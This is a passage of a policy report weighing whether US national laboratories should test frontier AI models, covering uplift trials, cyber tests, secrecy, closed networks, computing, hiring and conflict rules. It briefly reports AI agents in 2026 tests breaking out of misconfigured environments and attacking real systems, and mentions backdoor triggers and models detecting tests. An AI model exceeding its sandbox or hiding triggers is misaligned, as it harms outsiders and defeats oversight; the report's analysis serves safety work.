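The differences are far too small to show uplift. Four people succeeded at the first attempt. Even if o1 had no effect, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about one time in four. By the final measure, the groups differed by one person. The help from experts also made the task easier for everyone, which could have hidden a real effect.

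Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results consistent with uplift. In July 2025, five months before they published, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* had described the same work more confidently, as showing ways that AI can raise novices' skills.

The researchers learned more from watching people than from counting successes. In earlier trials, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. People found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its replacement, o1, did not make this mistake, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain equipment, which might stop a novice without hindering an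 expert.

The study used common materials, mentions no reliance on classified knowledge, and is open for anyone to read. It needed a well-equipped building, biologists to supervise beginners, an ethics board and permission to use the model. Los Alamos had all of these, as do many universities.

The trial was also slow. The results came out 17 months after the announcement, and by then OpenAI had released o1's successor, o3, in April 2025. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run such a trial for every new model. They recommend a few large studies to find where models help people most, followed by automated tests based on the findings. A national laboratory could do this well, since it can keep a team on a problem for years.

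### Biology and chemistry outside the laboratories

Developers and private firms now run much of the pre-release testing in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a benchmark of 322 questions about practical virology that deliberately leaves out openly hazardous material. It tested one model before release and published the model's score of 52 per cent. OpenAI has also moved bench work to the private sector at least once. Its *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a study with the start-up Red Queen Bio of how GPT-5 could improve a DNA-copying method.

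Anthropic ran more ambitious tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. One test paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus, and outside experts graded the plans. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. Anthropic reports that the graders thought the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

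The test measured a worrying ability, replacing rare expertise, but Anthropic could describe it in public because the task was entirely defensive. It shows how evaluators can avoid secrets by choosing their task well, though six pairs is a small sample and the result doesn't prove that the model would be equally good at designing a weapon.

For chemistry, Anthropic gave seven chemists access to the model and three only the internet, and had outside experts grade their plans. The model helped moderately, but it made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. The plans looked plausible on paper, but Anthropic noted that nobody had confirmed that the physics would work or that an attacker could produce enough. CAISSI's DualChem also used no classified answers.

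A closed government facility could test whether the chemistry in a written plan would work. Making even a small amount of a nerve agent requires legal permission, protective equipment and people who have done it before. Some of the laboratories may be able to do this, but evaluators would rarely need to, because testing a similar harmless reaction is usually enough.

Clearances could become more important as models improve. Anthropic distinguishes between a model's ability to help a person with basic training make a known weapon and its ability to help a strong team design a new one. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the second ability, but was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models. Scientists who know what past weapons programmes tried, and what failed, would be well placed to judge whether a model's idea was new and workable, and some of that history is classified.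 This is a reason for DOE to run the classified chemical and biological tests that the 2024 memorandum gave it, in addition to tests that others can run in the open.

Public reports already reflect the difference between biological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 devotes about 12 pages to biological risks, so readers can judge those tests in some detail. Anthropic worked with CAISI on some of them. The card devotes less than a page to nuclear and radiological risks, so readers have to take the nuclear tests on trust.

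### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Most cyber tests need no classified information. Criminals mostly attack software that anyone can obtain, so evaluators can copy it, put it on an isolated network and see whether a model breaks in. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on targets including the Firefox browser.

The NSA's secret tools are useful for comparing a model with the best human attackers, and some targets are also secret. In June 2026 a US official disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems within hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official did not say that the model had exploited them. Only cleared people could run that exercise or repair the systems. But the exercise tested the government's defences as much as the model, and a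 public test on ordinary software could have shown that Mythos was good at finding flaws.

Testing on industrial equipment is a better reason to use a national laboratory. A model that can attack an office network may not be able to disrupt a power grid, and testers can't find out by attacking a working grid. Idaho National Laboratory specialises in the security of industrial systems and could have a model attack real control equipment that serves no customers. These tests would need a closed site and engineers who know the equipment, but perhaps no secrets.

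Tests for loss of control depend least on state secrets, because the weights and training records that evaluators need belong to the developer. Anthropic invited UK AISI and the private groups Apollo Research and Andon Labs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 as part of its alignment assessment.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic also had to decide whether the model could replace its senior researchers or had doubled the pace of its AI progress. It relied on its staff's experience of using the model, and the outside evaluator METR reached similar conclusions. A security clearance would not help a national laboratory's scientists judge this any better than other people outside the company.

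### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of classified testing is the wait for clearances. DOE's Q clearance, which covers the most sensitive weapons information, requires an investigation into a person's past, finances and foreign contacts. It usually takes months, much longer than the 30 days of early access under the 2026 voluntary framework. A classified programme can respond quickly only if it keeps cleared staff ready.

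Requiring these clearances would also exclude many good candidates. With rare exceptions, DOE gives them only to US citizens, while a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States come from other countries. Some Americans would refuse too, because clearance holders accept limits on what they can publish and whom they can talk to. The loss is tolerable for nuclear questions, since that work mainly needs weapons scientists who already have clearances. But a programme to study deception by AI models would lose people with the skills it needs.

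Secrecy also makes it harder to work with allies. Britain is a partial exception, because a 1958 treaty lets it exchange nuclear weapons information with the United States. Researchers in Canada, France or Japan would usually learn only what DOE chose to release.

Perhaps the worst drawback of secrecy, here and in the NSA's tests, is that outsiders can't find mistakes. Anyone can see from the published percentages how little Anthropic's test shows about false alarms, but nobody outside the partnership can check NNSA's list of warning signs. If the list left out an important route to a weapon, the classifier could score 94.8 per cent on the test prompts and still miss every conversation about that route.

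The Federation of American Scientists warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The government should hold its own test results to the same standard. For nuclear evaluations of AI models, it can come closest by having a second cleared team repeat the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. Los Alamos could test a model one month and Livermore the next. This would catch some errors, but both teams might share the same assumptions, and neither would have to defend its methods in public.

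Anthropic had the money and contacts to arrange a Top Secret cloud, and a few other companies could do the same, but smaller developers may not be able to. Zhang and Henderson point out that informal talks with the government may work for a handful of large developers, but that others will need a clear way to get their models tested as they approach the same abilities. They recommend that the government tell developers when a model might produce Restricted Data and how to check for it. Anthropic's promise to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum helps, but a company outside the forum may not know whom to contact.

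NNSA could reduce these burdens by keeping the secret part of each test as small as possible. Cleared scientists would write the warning signs, check a sample of answers and tell the developer which subjects are dangerous. Uncleared researchers would build the software, test for false alarms and study how users bypass the safeguards. Anthropic and NNSA have already worked roughly this way. Their first year was slow partly because everything was new, so a standard procedure should speed up the work for the next developer.

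### Whether closed facilities make testing safer

A closed facility has advantages even when nothing in the test is classified. Several of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests because developers had misconfigured the test environments. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but they could reach the internet and attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise.

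Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain how its models behave. The change was modest, but Anthropic has far more experience with such tests than any weapons laboratory.

Physical isolation would probably have prevented these accidents. An ordinary test environment relies on software settings to keep a model off the internet, and one wrong setting can give it access without anyone noticing. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, so a wrong setting matters much less. The weapons laboratories have run networks like this for decades, and their staff are used to checking every device that enters or leaves the building.

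But isolation would not have suited the UK AISI test that harmed outsiders, unless the institute had built copies of the websites, code libraries and other online services that attackers use. Such copies are expensive to build well and need constant updating. If they are poor, the model looks less capable than it is or can detect that it is being tested. Evaluators might reasonably run the most dangerous experiments on a closed network and accept less realistic results, while running milder ones on the real internet with close monitoring.

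A closed network also doesn't have to be at a laboratory. A developer could build one on its own premises, and CAISI could rent one. The laboratories' advantage is their discipline and experience. Other institutions could learn from them for less than it would cost Congress to move all the testing to Livermore.

Bringing frontier models to a laboratory also creates a security risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that the laboratories' scientific partnerships with AI companies give spies more ways in. The networks that hold classified weapons work have no outside connection, though CSIS notes that they can still be attacked. Much of the laboratories' other work takes place on less protected systems, alongside data and software that companies and universities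 share. A hacker trying to steal a commercial model could also obtain information related to the nuclear programme.

CSIS also worries about how the government would interpret such a break-in. If Chinese hackers stole a model from a company in San Francisco, Washington would treat it as commercial espionage. If they stole the same model from a computer at Los Alamos, officials might think the hackers were scouting the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully. CSIS sees a possible benefit, since fear of a strong response could deter some attackers. That protection is risky because it works only if the attackers know what else is on the network.

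These warnings are about scientific partnerships, and testing could make the problem worse. An evaluator needs models that the developer has not released, sometimes without their safeguards, which are the versions a spy would most want. The weights are also easy to carry, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a credit card.

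CSIS still supports the partnerships, provided that security comes first, because AI could help the laboratories find faults in the nuclear stockpile and defend their networks. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, so testing adds less risk than it would if the laboratories had no frontier models. But each new developer's weights would give spies another reason to target the laboratories.

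The early work with Anthropic suggests a way to limit this risk. NNSA's experts tested Claude in a secure commercial cloud, so it did not have to share a computer with weapon designs. A test about weapon design will still need a classified system, but that system can hold only one model and a set of test questions. Congress could add a requirement to the ATOMIC Act that NNSA keep developers' models off any network that carries its weapons work.

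## Whether the laboratories' computers and staff suit the work

NNSA's experts tested Claude in a commercial cloud and did not need the laboratories' supercomputers, which supporters of the laboratories often cite. Running an already trained model takes fairly little computing, and a laboratory could do many evaluations with a few dozen chips. It would have more trouble finding enough AI researchers.

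### The main machines

El Capitan, at Livermore, was the world's fastest supercomputer until June 2026, when TOP500 (2026) ranked LineShine, a Chinese machine, first. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne, came third and fourth. The leading places were the same in TOP500's November list.

A machine's rank is a poor guide to how well it runs AI. The ranking measures how fast a computer solves equations with 64-bit numbers, which are precise enough for simulating a nuclear explosion. AI models need much less precision and usually work with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which modern chips handle far faster. Each chip in Lux, a new AI machine at Oak Ridge, has a theoretical peak of 5,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers but only 78 trillion with 64-bit numbers, according to the OLCF, the computing facility that runs it.

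| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | 64-bit speed (exaflops) | Mixed-precision speed (exaflops) | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 1.81 | 16.7 | Classified weapons simulation |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 37,888 AMD MI250X | 1.35 | 11.4 | Open science |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max | 1.01 | 11.6 | Open science |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 0.22 | – | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying partners |
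| Venado | Los Alamos | About 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | 0.10 | – | National security research |

The mixed-precision test is closer to AI work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports El Capitan's result, and DataCentreNews UK reports those for Frontier and Aurora. For Lux, the OLCF lists theoretical peaks of 20 exaflops for training models and 40 for running them. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, said in 2025 that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance. That would be about 50 exaflops on this test, more than either peak.

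El Capitan would be the most awkward of these machines for testing AI. It is in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility and mainly serves the programme that simulates nuclear weapons, according to LLNL's *Reference Systems*. Putting a developer's model there would bring back the security problem that NNSA avoided by using a separate cloud. Livermore also has Tuolumne, an unclassified machine of the same design with about a tenth as many chips, but LLNL lists its availability as limited.

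DOE is planning much larger AI machines with industry. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two for Argonne. Equinox, expected to be delivered in 2026, would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice would have 100,000. Solstice would draw 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*, nearly seven times as much as El Capitan. Solstice may be some way off, since Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that it is unclear who is paying for it, where it will stand or exactly what research it is for. Oak Ridge's next flagship, Discovery, should arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029, according to Verdict.

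### How they compare with developers' clusters

The laboratories own a very small share of the world's AI computing. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that companies and governments have installed the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The five machines in the table together have about 150,000 AI chips. Even if each chip matched an H100, which many do not, they would make up about 1 per cent of the total.

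A single developer can have more chips than that. In 2025 xAI already had about 200,000 in its Memphis cluster, all for AI, while the laboratories share theirs among climate scientists, physicists, weapons designers and many others.

The gap is probably growing. TOP500's November list had only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres, which are taking much of the new hardware.

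### How much computing the work needs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights, and many large models use only some of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. For each token, a model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every active parameter.

Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters, and evaluators give it 1,000 hacking tasks that take a million tokens each. That makes a billion tokens, so the whole evaluation needs about

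2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 4 × 10^20 operations.

At a sustained 10^18 operations a second, a cautious figure for El Capitan, Frontier or Aurora, the work would take 400 seconds.

In practice the evaluation would take longer, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. An AI agent also has to wait while its commands run. If these delays cut the speed by 99 per cent, the evaluation would take about 11 hours.

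Evaluators could do this on a single node of the Lux supercomputer, which has more than 500. Each node has eight chips and 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Running at a twentieth of its theoretical peak speed, one node would process the billion tokens in about 56 hours.

Training a frontier model on El Capitan would take much longer. At the same 10^18 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in some of the bills before Congress, would take a little over three years. Livermore would have to stop simulating weapons on the machine for all that time, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. If engineers could sustain five times the speed by using less precise arithmetic, the run would still take about 230 days. The leading models of 2026 probably took several times more than 10^26 operations to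 train.

Solstice, one of two machines that Oracle is to build at Argonne, could change this. Tom's Hardware gives the pair a combined peak of up to 2,200 exaflops. At a twentieth of that speed, they could do 10^26 operations in ten or eleven days. But they would also have to serve DOE's other scientists, and developers will have bigger clusters by the time these are running.

Most alignment experiments need far less computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running a model. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or seven minutes at 10^18 operations a second. A team could do 1,000 such experiments in about five days of machine time.

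The laboratories' computers are fast enough for evaluations and much alignment research, but too slow for studying problems that appear only during training at the largest scale. Laboratory researchers could look for those problems only if a developer shared its training records and earlier versions of the model.

### Getting time on a machine

DOE allocates up to 60 per cent of the time on Frontier and Aurora through a yearly competition called INCITE. Researchers had to apply by 15 June 2026 for time in 2027, according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). In the previous round, DOE planned to announce the winners in November and give them access the following year, as ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access* reports.

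If a developer had finished a worrying model in July 2026, an evaluator who wanted INCITE time to test it would already have missed the application deadline. On the same schedule, the next round would provide access in January 2028, 18 months after the model was finished and long after any early access under the voluntary framework had ended.

A sensible evaluator would apply for time before knowing which models it would test, and INCITE awards can last up to three years, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. But INCITE is meant for projects that need an enormous computer, so an evaluation that fits on a handful of nodes would not qualify. INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, according to its *Call for Proposals*. A node-hour is the use of one node for an hour.

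A second yearly competition allocates 10 to 30 per cent of the computing time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The directors of the Oak Ridge and Argonne computing facilities also control some time, which researchers can request whenever they like. Scientists often use this time to prepare a larger proposal, but it would also suit a small evaluation well.

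On Lux, paying partners can start in any month, but they have to commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. That would be enough for more than 3,000 evaluations like the one above. A tester who wanted to examine one model for a week would do better to rent chips from a cloud company.

DOE could change all this fairly easily, since it has already set aside half of Lux for the Genesis Mission. It could reserve another 20 nodes, about 4 per cent of the machine, for testing AI models at short notice. A laboratory could also buy a few nodes and put them on an isolated network. Either arrangement would serve evaluators better than a sought-after allocation on Frontier.

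### Weights and software

Developers often let outside testers question a model on the developer's own servers. For this, a laboratory needs little more than a secure connection and does not need its supercomputers. The supercomputers become useful when a developer hands over the model's weights, either because the test questions are classified or because researchers want to retrain the model or study its inner workings. Most developers are reluctant to hand over weights, however fast the laboratory's computers are.

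The model then has to run on the laboratory's chips. El Capitan, Frontier and Lux use AMD chips, and Aurora uses Intel chips. Developers mostly use chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, and write their software to suit them. Moving a model to different chips can take weeks of engineering. Engineers also have to check that the model still gives the same answers, because otherwise the laboratory would be testing a slightly different system. Venado would be easier to use, since it has Nvidia chips and already runs OpenAI's models.

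Scheduling can also cause problems. On most supercomputers, a scientist submits a job, waits in a queue and collects the results when it finishes. A cyber evaluation needs a model that stays available for hours or days, along with many small mock networks for it to attack. Lux can do both because it has one system for queued jobs and another for services that run continuously. An evaluator using an older machine might have to build much of this from scratch.

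Developers would also ask who else uses the machine. Frontier and Lux have what DOE calls Moderate security controls, which allow export-controlled data. The OLCF plans to add stricter controls that would allow military technology and private health records. Those controls may be enough for most commercial software. But the weights of an unreleased frontier model can be worth billions of dollars, and INCITE accepts applicants from around the world, so a small separate cluster would again be the better choice.

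### What the laboratories' AI researchers work on

The laboratories already do some research on AI security. Most of it is about robustness, or whether a model keeps working properly when someone attacks it or feeds it bad data. Alignment research is about whether a model pursues the right aims even when nobody is attacking it. The two subjects overlap, but an expert in one may know little about the other.

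Livermore's Mjölnir testbed, which opened in April 2026, is a good example of robustness work. Power companies and their suppliers upload AI models that help run or plan the electricity grid, then attack those models. The results show how likely each model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something fails, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

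Suppose a power company uses a model to predict demand for electricity. An attacker who slightly altered the weather readings might make the forecast much too low, so that the company started too few generators. Tests on Mjölnir could show which of two models resisted this attack better. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* lists the testbed's users as utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories and research organisations. These are mainly buyers and suppliers of energy models, and a frontier developer would have little reason to upload an unreleased chatbot there.

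Oak Ridge comes closer to what a frontier evaluator needs. Its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) has a tool, Lantern, for studying attacks on AI models quickly and interactively. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reports that the center was also preparing Photon, a tool for evaluating large numbers of models. Edmon Begoli, CAISER's director, said that people take many months to assess a system that an agency may want to use within a month, so the center wants to automate assessments on supercomputers.

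Begoli also said, "We still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions", and hoped the two tools would help. Alignment researchers have the same problem, and some of CAISER's skills would carry over. For example, a team that knows how to find inputs that break a model could help look for a secret phrase that makes a model insert security flaws into code. The team would have less experience judging whether a model was deceiving its testers for reasons of its own.

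Los Alamos has worked directly with a frontier model, OpenAI's o1, in its small biology trial. But that trial tested whether the model was useful to people, not whether it had aims its designers did not intend.

Argonne has focused more on AI for science, including AuroraGPT, a project to train models on scientific text and data. Pacific Northwest and Sandia would probably contribute most in cybersecurity, where both have long experience. Any of these laboratories may also do unpublished alignment research, but secret work would do little to attract researchers or help others in the field.

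DOE's funding also favours science. In July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects of the Genesis Mission. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) lists finding the causes of chronic disease, detecting biological threats and designing weapons faster among the programme's wider challenges. DOE had earlier announced $293 million for work on 26 challenges, and these do include the cybersecurity of AI tools. Split equally, the money would come to about $11 million per challenge.

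These priorities date back to at least 2023, when laboratory staff wrote a 200-page plan for AI research at DOE (Taylor 2023, *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*). The plan proposed six main areas, including models for scientific discovery, faster simulations, the control of complex machines and the writing of software, but not alignment. The staff acknowledged that nobody can fully explain how AI models reach their conclusions, but they treated this mainly as an obstacle to using the models.

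Rick Stevens of Argonne, who helped organise the plan, told senators that only DOE and NNSA could responsibly develop AI with a strong focus on science, energy and national security. But he added that the department was "probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation". Testing a model is a smaller job than regulating its developer, and he said this before any of the current bills existed. His reservation is still significant because he was one of the laboratories' leading advocates.

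On the published evidence, the laboratories have useful security-testing teams and many people who use AI in science, but no alignment teams comparable to those at the leading developers. They could build on CAISER for evaluations of cyberattacks, but they would have to hire people for alignment research.

### Pay, hiring and freedom to publish

Pay for most federal employees is capped at a little under $200,000 a year. AI companies often pay new PhDs roughly $400,000, and senior researchers $1 million or more, based on the multiples of that cap that the Federation of American Scientists gives.

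The contractor-run laboratories are free of this limit, but they still have to find the money. Livermore's total funding in 2025 was about $397,000 per employee, which had to cover buildings, equipment and supercomputers as well as salaries. A developer may pay one new graduate about that much. Hiring 30 senior AI researchers at $1 million each would use all of the $30 million a year that the Department of Energy AI Act would have guaranteed to each of its new centres, leaving none of it for chips.

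A large pay gap within a laboratory would cause problems too. A weapons designer with 25 years of experience might reasonably object to earning a quarter as much as a newly hired AI researcher.

| | NIST's AI testing centre | National laboratories | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Federal limit for most staff | Set by the operating contractor within what DOE will approve, so usually well below industry | Often twice the federal limit for new PhDs and at least five times for senior researchers |
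| Hiring | Slow federal process | More flexible, though clearances delay secret work | Fast, with few outside rules |
| Citizenship | Employees usually have to be US citizens | Foreign scientists can do open work; secret work nearly always needs a citizen | Can hire anyone with permission to work |
| Publication | Mostly open, except for secret or proprietary results | Open for most science, after a review for sensitive information | The company decides |

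The laboratories do better than NIST on hiring. Federal rules make it difficult to recruit technical staff quickly, and the Federation notes that top researchers may also own shares in private companies, which complicates taking a government job. The contractors that run the laboratories can make offers much as a university would, but they still have to deal with the shares, since a laboratory cannot sensibly let someone evaluate a company they partly own.

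The laboratories can also employ people whom NIST usually cannot. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley have many foreign scientists on open projects, but since April 2025 federal law has mostly kept citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the weapons laboratories' non-public areas. Many of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so an alignment group at Los Alamos would have far fewer candidates than one at Berkeley.

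Freedom to publish is probably the best thing a laboratory could offer researchers, as it would be for the Federation's proposed centre. A laboratory could promise them long projects, good computers and their names on papers. But it could not promise freedom to publish work on a developer's unreleased model, because the developer would want to approve anything that described the model's weights or training, just as it would with its own staff.

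UK AISI's success in hiring suggests that researchers will accept lower pay for work they think important. But its recruits joined an institute full of people with the same interests, and the national laboratories might spread their recruits too thinly. The Department of Energy AI Act would have created at least eight centres. Forty alignment researchers would make a respectable group at one laboratory, but if they were split into groups of five across eight laboratories, most of their colleagues would be physicists.

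Location could help some laboratories recruit. Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley are close enough to San Francisco that a researcher could leave an AI developer there to join them without moving house. A researcher whose partner also works in AI might find it hard to accept a job at Los Alamos, in the mountains of New Mexico.

The laboratories also risk losing the AI experts they have. In 2023 a DOE advisory committee warned that many staff might leave for private companies as a big supercomputing project ended with no certain successor. The Genesis Mission has since given them plenty of work, but industry pay has made leaving more tempting. A testing programme with no guaranteed funding, such as the one in S. 2938, would give ambitious researchers little reason to stay.

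These problems matter much less for evaluations that depend on other kinds of expertise. A test of nuclear knowledge might need ten weapons scientists, who already work at the laboratories, and two or three AI researchers to run the model and check for cheating. A laboratory could afford that, but an alignment programme would need mostly AI researchers.

### Bringing in researchers from elsewhere

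Supporters can reply that the laboratories do not have to employ the alignment researchers. Scientists at universities already use Frontier and Aurora from their own offices, and DOE could give alignment researchers grants and computing time on the same terms. If each project cost about as much as one of UK AISI's alignment grants, $30 million would pay for roughly 50 projects, compared with 30 senior researchers at industry rates.

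Some researchers could also spend a year or two at a laboratory while keeping their university jobs and any tenure, and the laboratory's own staff would learn from working alongside them. Developers could lend staff too, but the laboratory would have to keep them away from tests of their employer's models.

Much of alignment research would suit remote work. Researchers don't need a developer's permission to plant flaws in open models and then try to find them. Open models are only months behind closed ones in UK AISI's cyber tests, so most lessons from studying them should still apply to frontier models.

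Shared access for outside researchers would work badly for unreleased models. A developer that hesitates to give its weights to Livermore is unlikely to let 50 university teams log in and retrain them. A few people could do such experiments on site, on an isolated system, and publish whatever the developer allowed. DOE would still need its own AI staff to choose the projects, help users and notice bad results. Its computing centres now offer mainly technical support. NERSC, the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley, tells applicants for its AI programme that staff can advise them on running their work efficiently but generally not on developing models.

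The larger difficulty is that researchers who work remotely can use almost any computer. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that the University of Texas opened Horizon, the country's most powerful academic supercomputer, to its first users in November 2026. The National Science Foundation paid for the machine, which was built with AI research in mind. Cloud companies also rent out Nvidia chips by the hour, with no yearly deadline. To make its machines the better choice for alignment research on open models, DOE would therefore have to offer free time and a quick application.

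## Contractor management and conflicts of interest

Some of the computing available to the national laboratories now comes from AI companies. In October 2026, 11 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to DOE's Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A laboratory that tested these companies' models for dangerous abilities would be judging companies that support its own research.

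Conflicts of interest could arise in three places. The contractors that run a laboratory may do business with AI developers. The laboratory may depend on a developer's models, or build risky models itself. DOE, which funds and supervises the laboratories, is promoting AI as a tool for science. The existing rules deal fairly well with the contractors, less well with the laboratories and hardly at all with DOE.

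### How DOE governs a laboratory

Many operating contractors are companies created for a single contract, so their names reveal little about who is behind them.

| Laboratory | Organisations behind the operating contractor | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Battelle, Texas A&M University System, University of California | NNSA |
| Lawrence Livermore | University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies, Amentum | NNSA |
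| Sandia | Honeywell | NNSA |
| Oak Ridge | University of Tennessee, Battelle | Office of Science |
| Argonne | University of Chicago | Office of Science |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle | Office of Science |

DOE keeps a federal office at or near each site to oversee safety, security and spending. Only the contracting officer can add work to the contract and commit the government to pay for it. DOE's inspector general and Congress's auditors can also investigate.

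Every year DOE grades the contractor. The Office of Science gives letter grades for scientific results, management, safety and security, while NNSA uses ratings from unsatisfactory to excellent. The grades determine how much of the available fee the contractor earns, and good grades make it easier to keep the contract.

The fee is a fairly weak incentive. If the University of Chicago's fee were 1 per cent of Argonne's $1.3 billion in operating costs, it would earn $13 million. If partnerships with industry counted for a twentieth of the grade, the university could lose at most $650,000 by neglecting them. Losing the contract would hurt much more, because running a national laboratory brings prestige and gives the university's professors access to rare equipment.

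Before extending a contract, DOE has to review the laboratory's performance, objectivity and independence, and whether it still needs the laboratory. The head of the agency makes the final decision, according to a summary by the contracting website SamSearch. So the Secretary of Energy would judge whether a laboratory had stayed independent of AI companies, including those DOE had recruited as partners.

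### What the conflict rules require

The federal rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires FFRDCs to act objectively and independently, without conflicts of interest, and to disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them. DOE repeats these duties in its laboratory contracts, using the clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024). Neither text requires a laboratory to tell Congress, CAISI or the public about a conflict.

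DOE's more detailed clause, *952.209-72 Organizational conflicts of interest* (2009), covers the contractor and any affiliate that controls it or that it controls. Contractors may not advise DOE on their own products, or on another company's product if they have been "substantially involved" in developing or marketing it. Federal procurement rules count studies and evaluations as such advice, so a test of a frontier model would probably qualify.

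Under this clause, a laboratory that had trained a model with a developer therefore could not test it unless the contracting officer ordered the test in writing. The specific ban doesn't mention laboratories that merely use a model every day without having helped to develop or market it, but their scientists might still want to stay on good terms with the developer. A strict contracting officer could object to this too, because the clause's stated purpose is to prevent bias from any financial, contractual or organisational interest.

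If a new conflict appears during the contract, the contractor must disclose it immediately and in full, and may propose ways to avoid or reduce it. DOE can end the contract if the contractor hides a conflict. The contracting officer can waive the restrictions in writing when this is in the government's best interests, but the clause doesn't require DOE to publish the waiver.

Another clause gives laboratories a reason to work with developers. *970.5227-3 Technology transfer mission* (2024) makes partnership with industry part of a laboratory's mission, to help American companies compete. DOE considers performance on this mission when it grades the contractor each year. Berkeley Lab's *Technology Transfer* notes that the University of California's contract for Lawrence Berkeley contains the clause.

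The technology transfer clause bars a scientist from a substantial role in a CRADA if a spouse, parent, child or sibling has a financial interest in the partner company, or if the scientist is negotiating for a job with someone who has such an interest. DOE can make an exception if the interest is too small to matter. These protections are useful when developers are trying to hire the same people, but they apply only to CRADAs, so DOE would have to extend them if a laboratory tested a model under a different kind of agreement.

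The clause also requires the contractor to notify DOE before evaluating, on DOE's behalf, a proposal from a company that licenses the contractor's inventions, but the contractor doesn't have to recuse itself.

Work for anyone other than DOE falls under *970.5217-1 Strategic partnership projects program* (2024). The sponsor has to pay the full cost, and the laboratory can't start until DOE approves the project. The ban on competing with private firms also applies, so DOE might have to refuse if CAISI or a developer wanted to pay Oak Ridge for an ordinary cyber evaluation.

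### The contractor's conflict

Most of the organisations behind the operating contractors don't sell frontier models, but several have ties to companies that do. In October 2024 Honeywell and Google Cloud announced they would combine Google's Gemini models with Honeywell's industrial data and software. Texas A&M University became a founding member of NextGenAI, a research consortium that OpenAI set up in March 2025 with $50 million in grants, access to its models and funding for computing. Bechtel builds large industrial projects, including data centres, so AI companies are potential customers.

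The clearest conflict would involve Honeywell, which sells software that includes Google's Gemini. If Sandia found a serious flaw in Gemini, the finding could hurt sales of that software. The conflict clause would apply to Honeywell because it controls Sandia's contractor, and DOE would have to decide whether selling software that includes Gemini amounts to marketing Gemini. A careful contracting officer would probably assign the Gemini evaluation to another laboratory.

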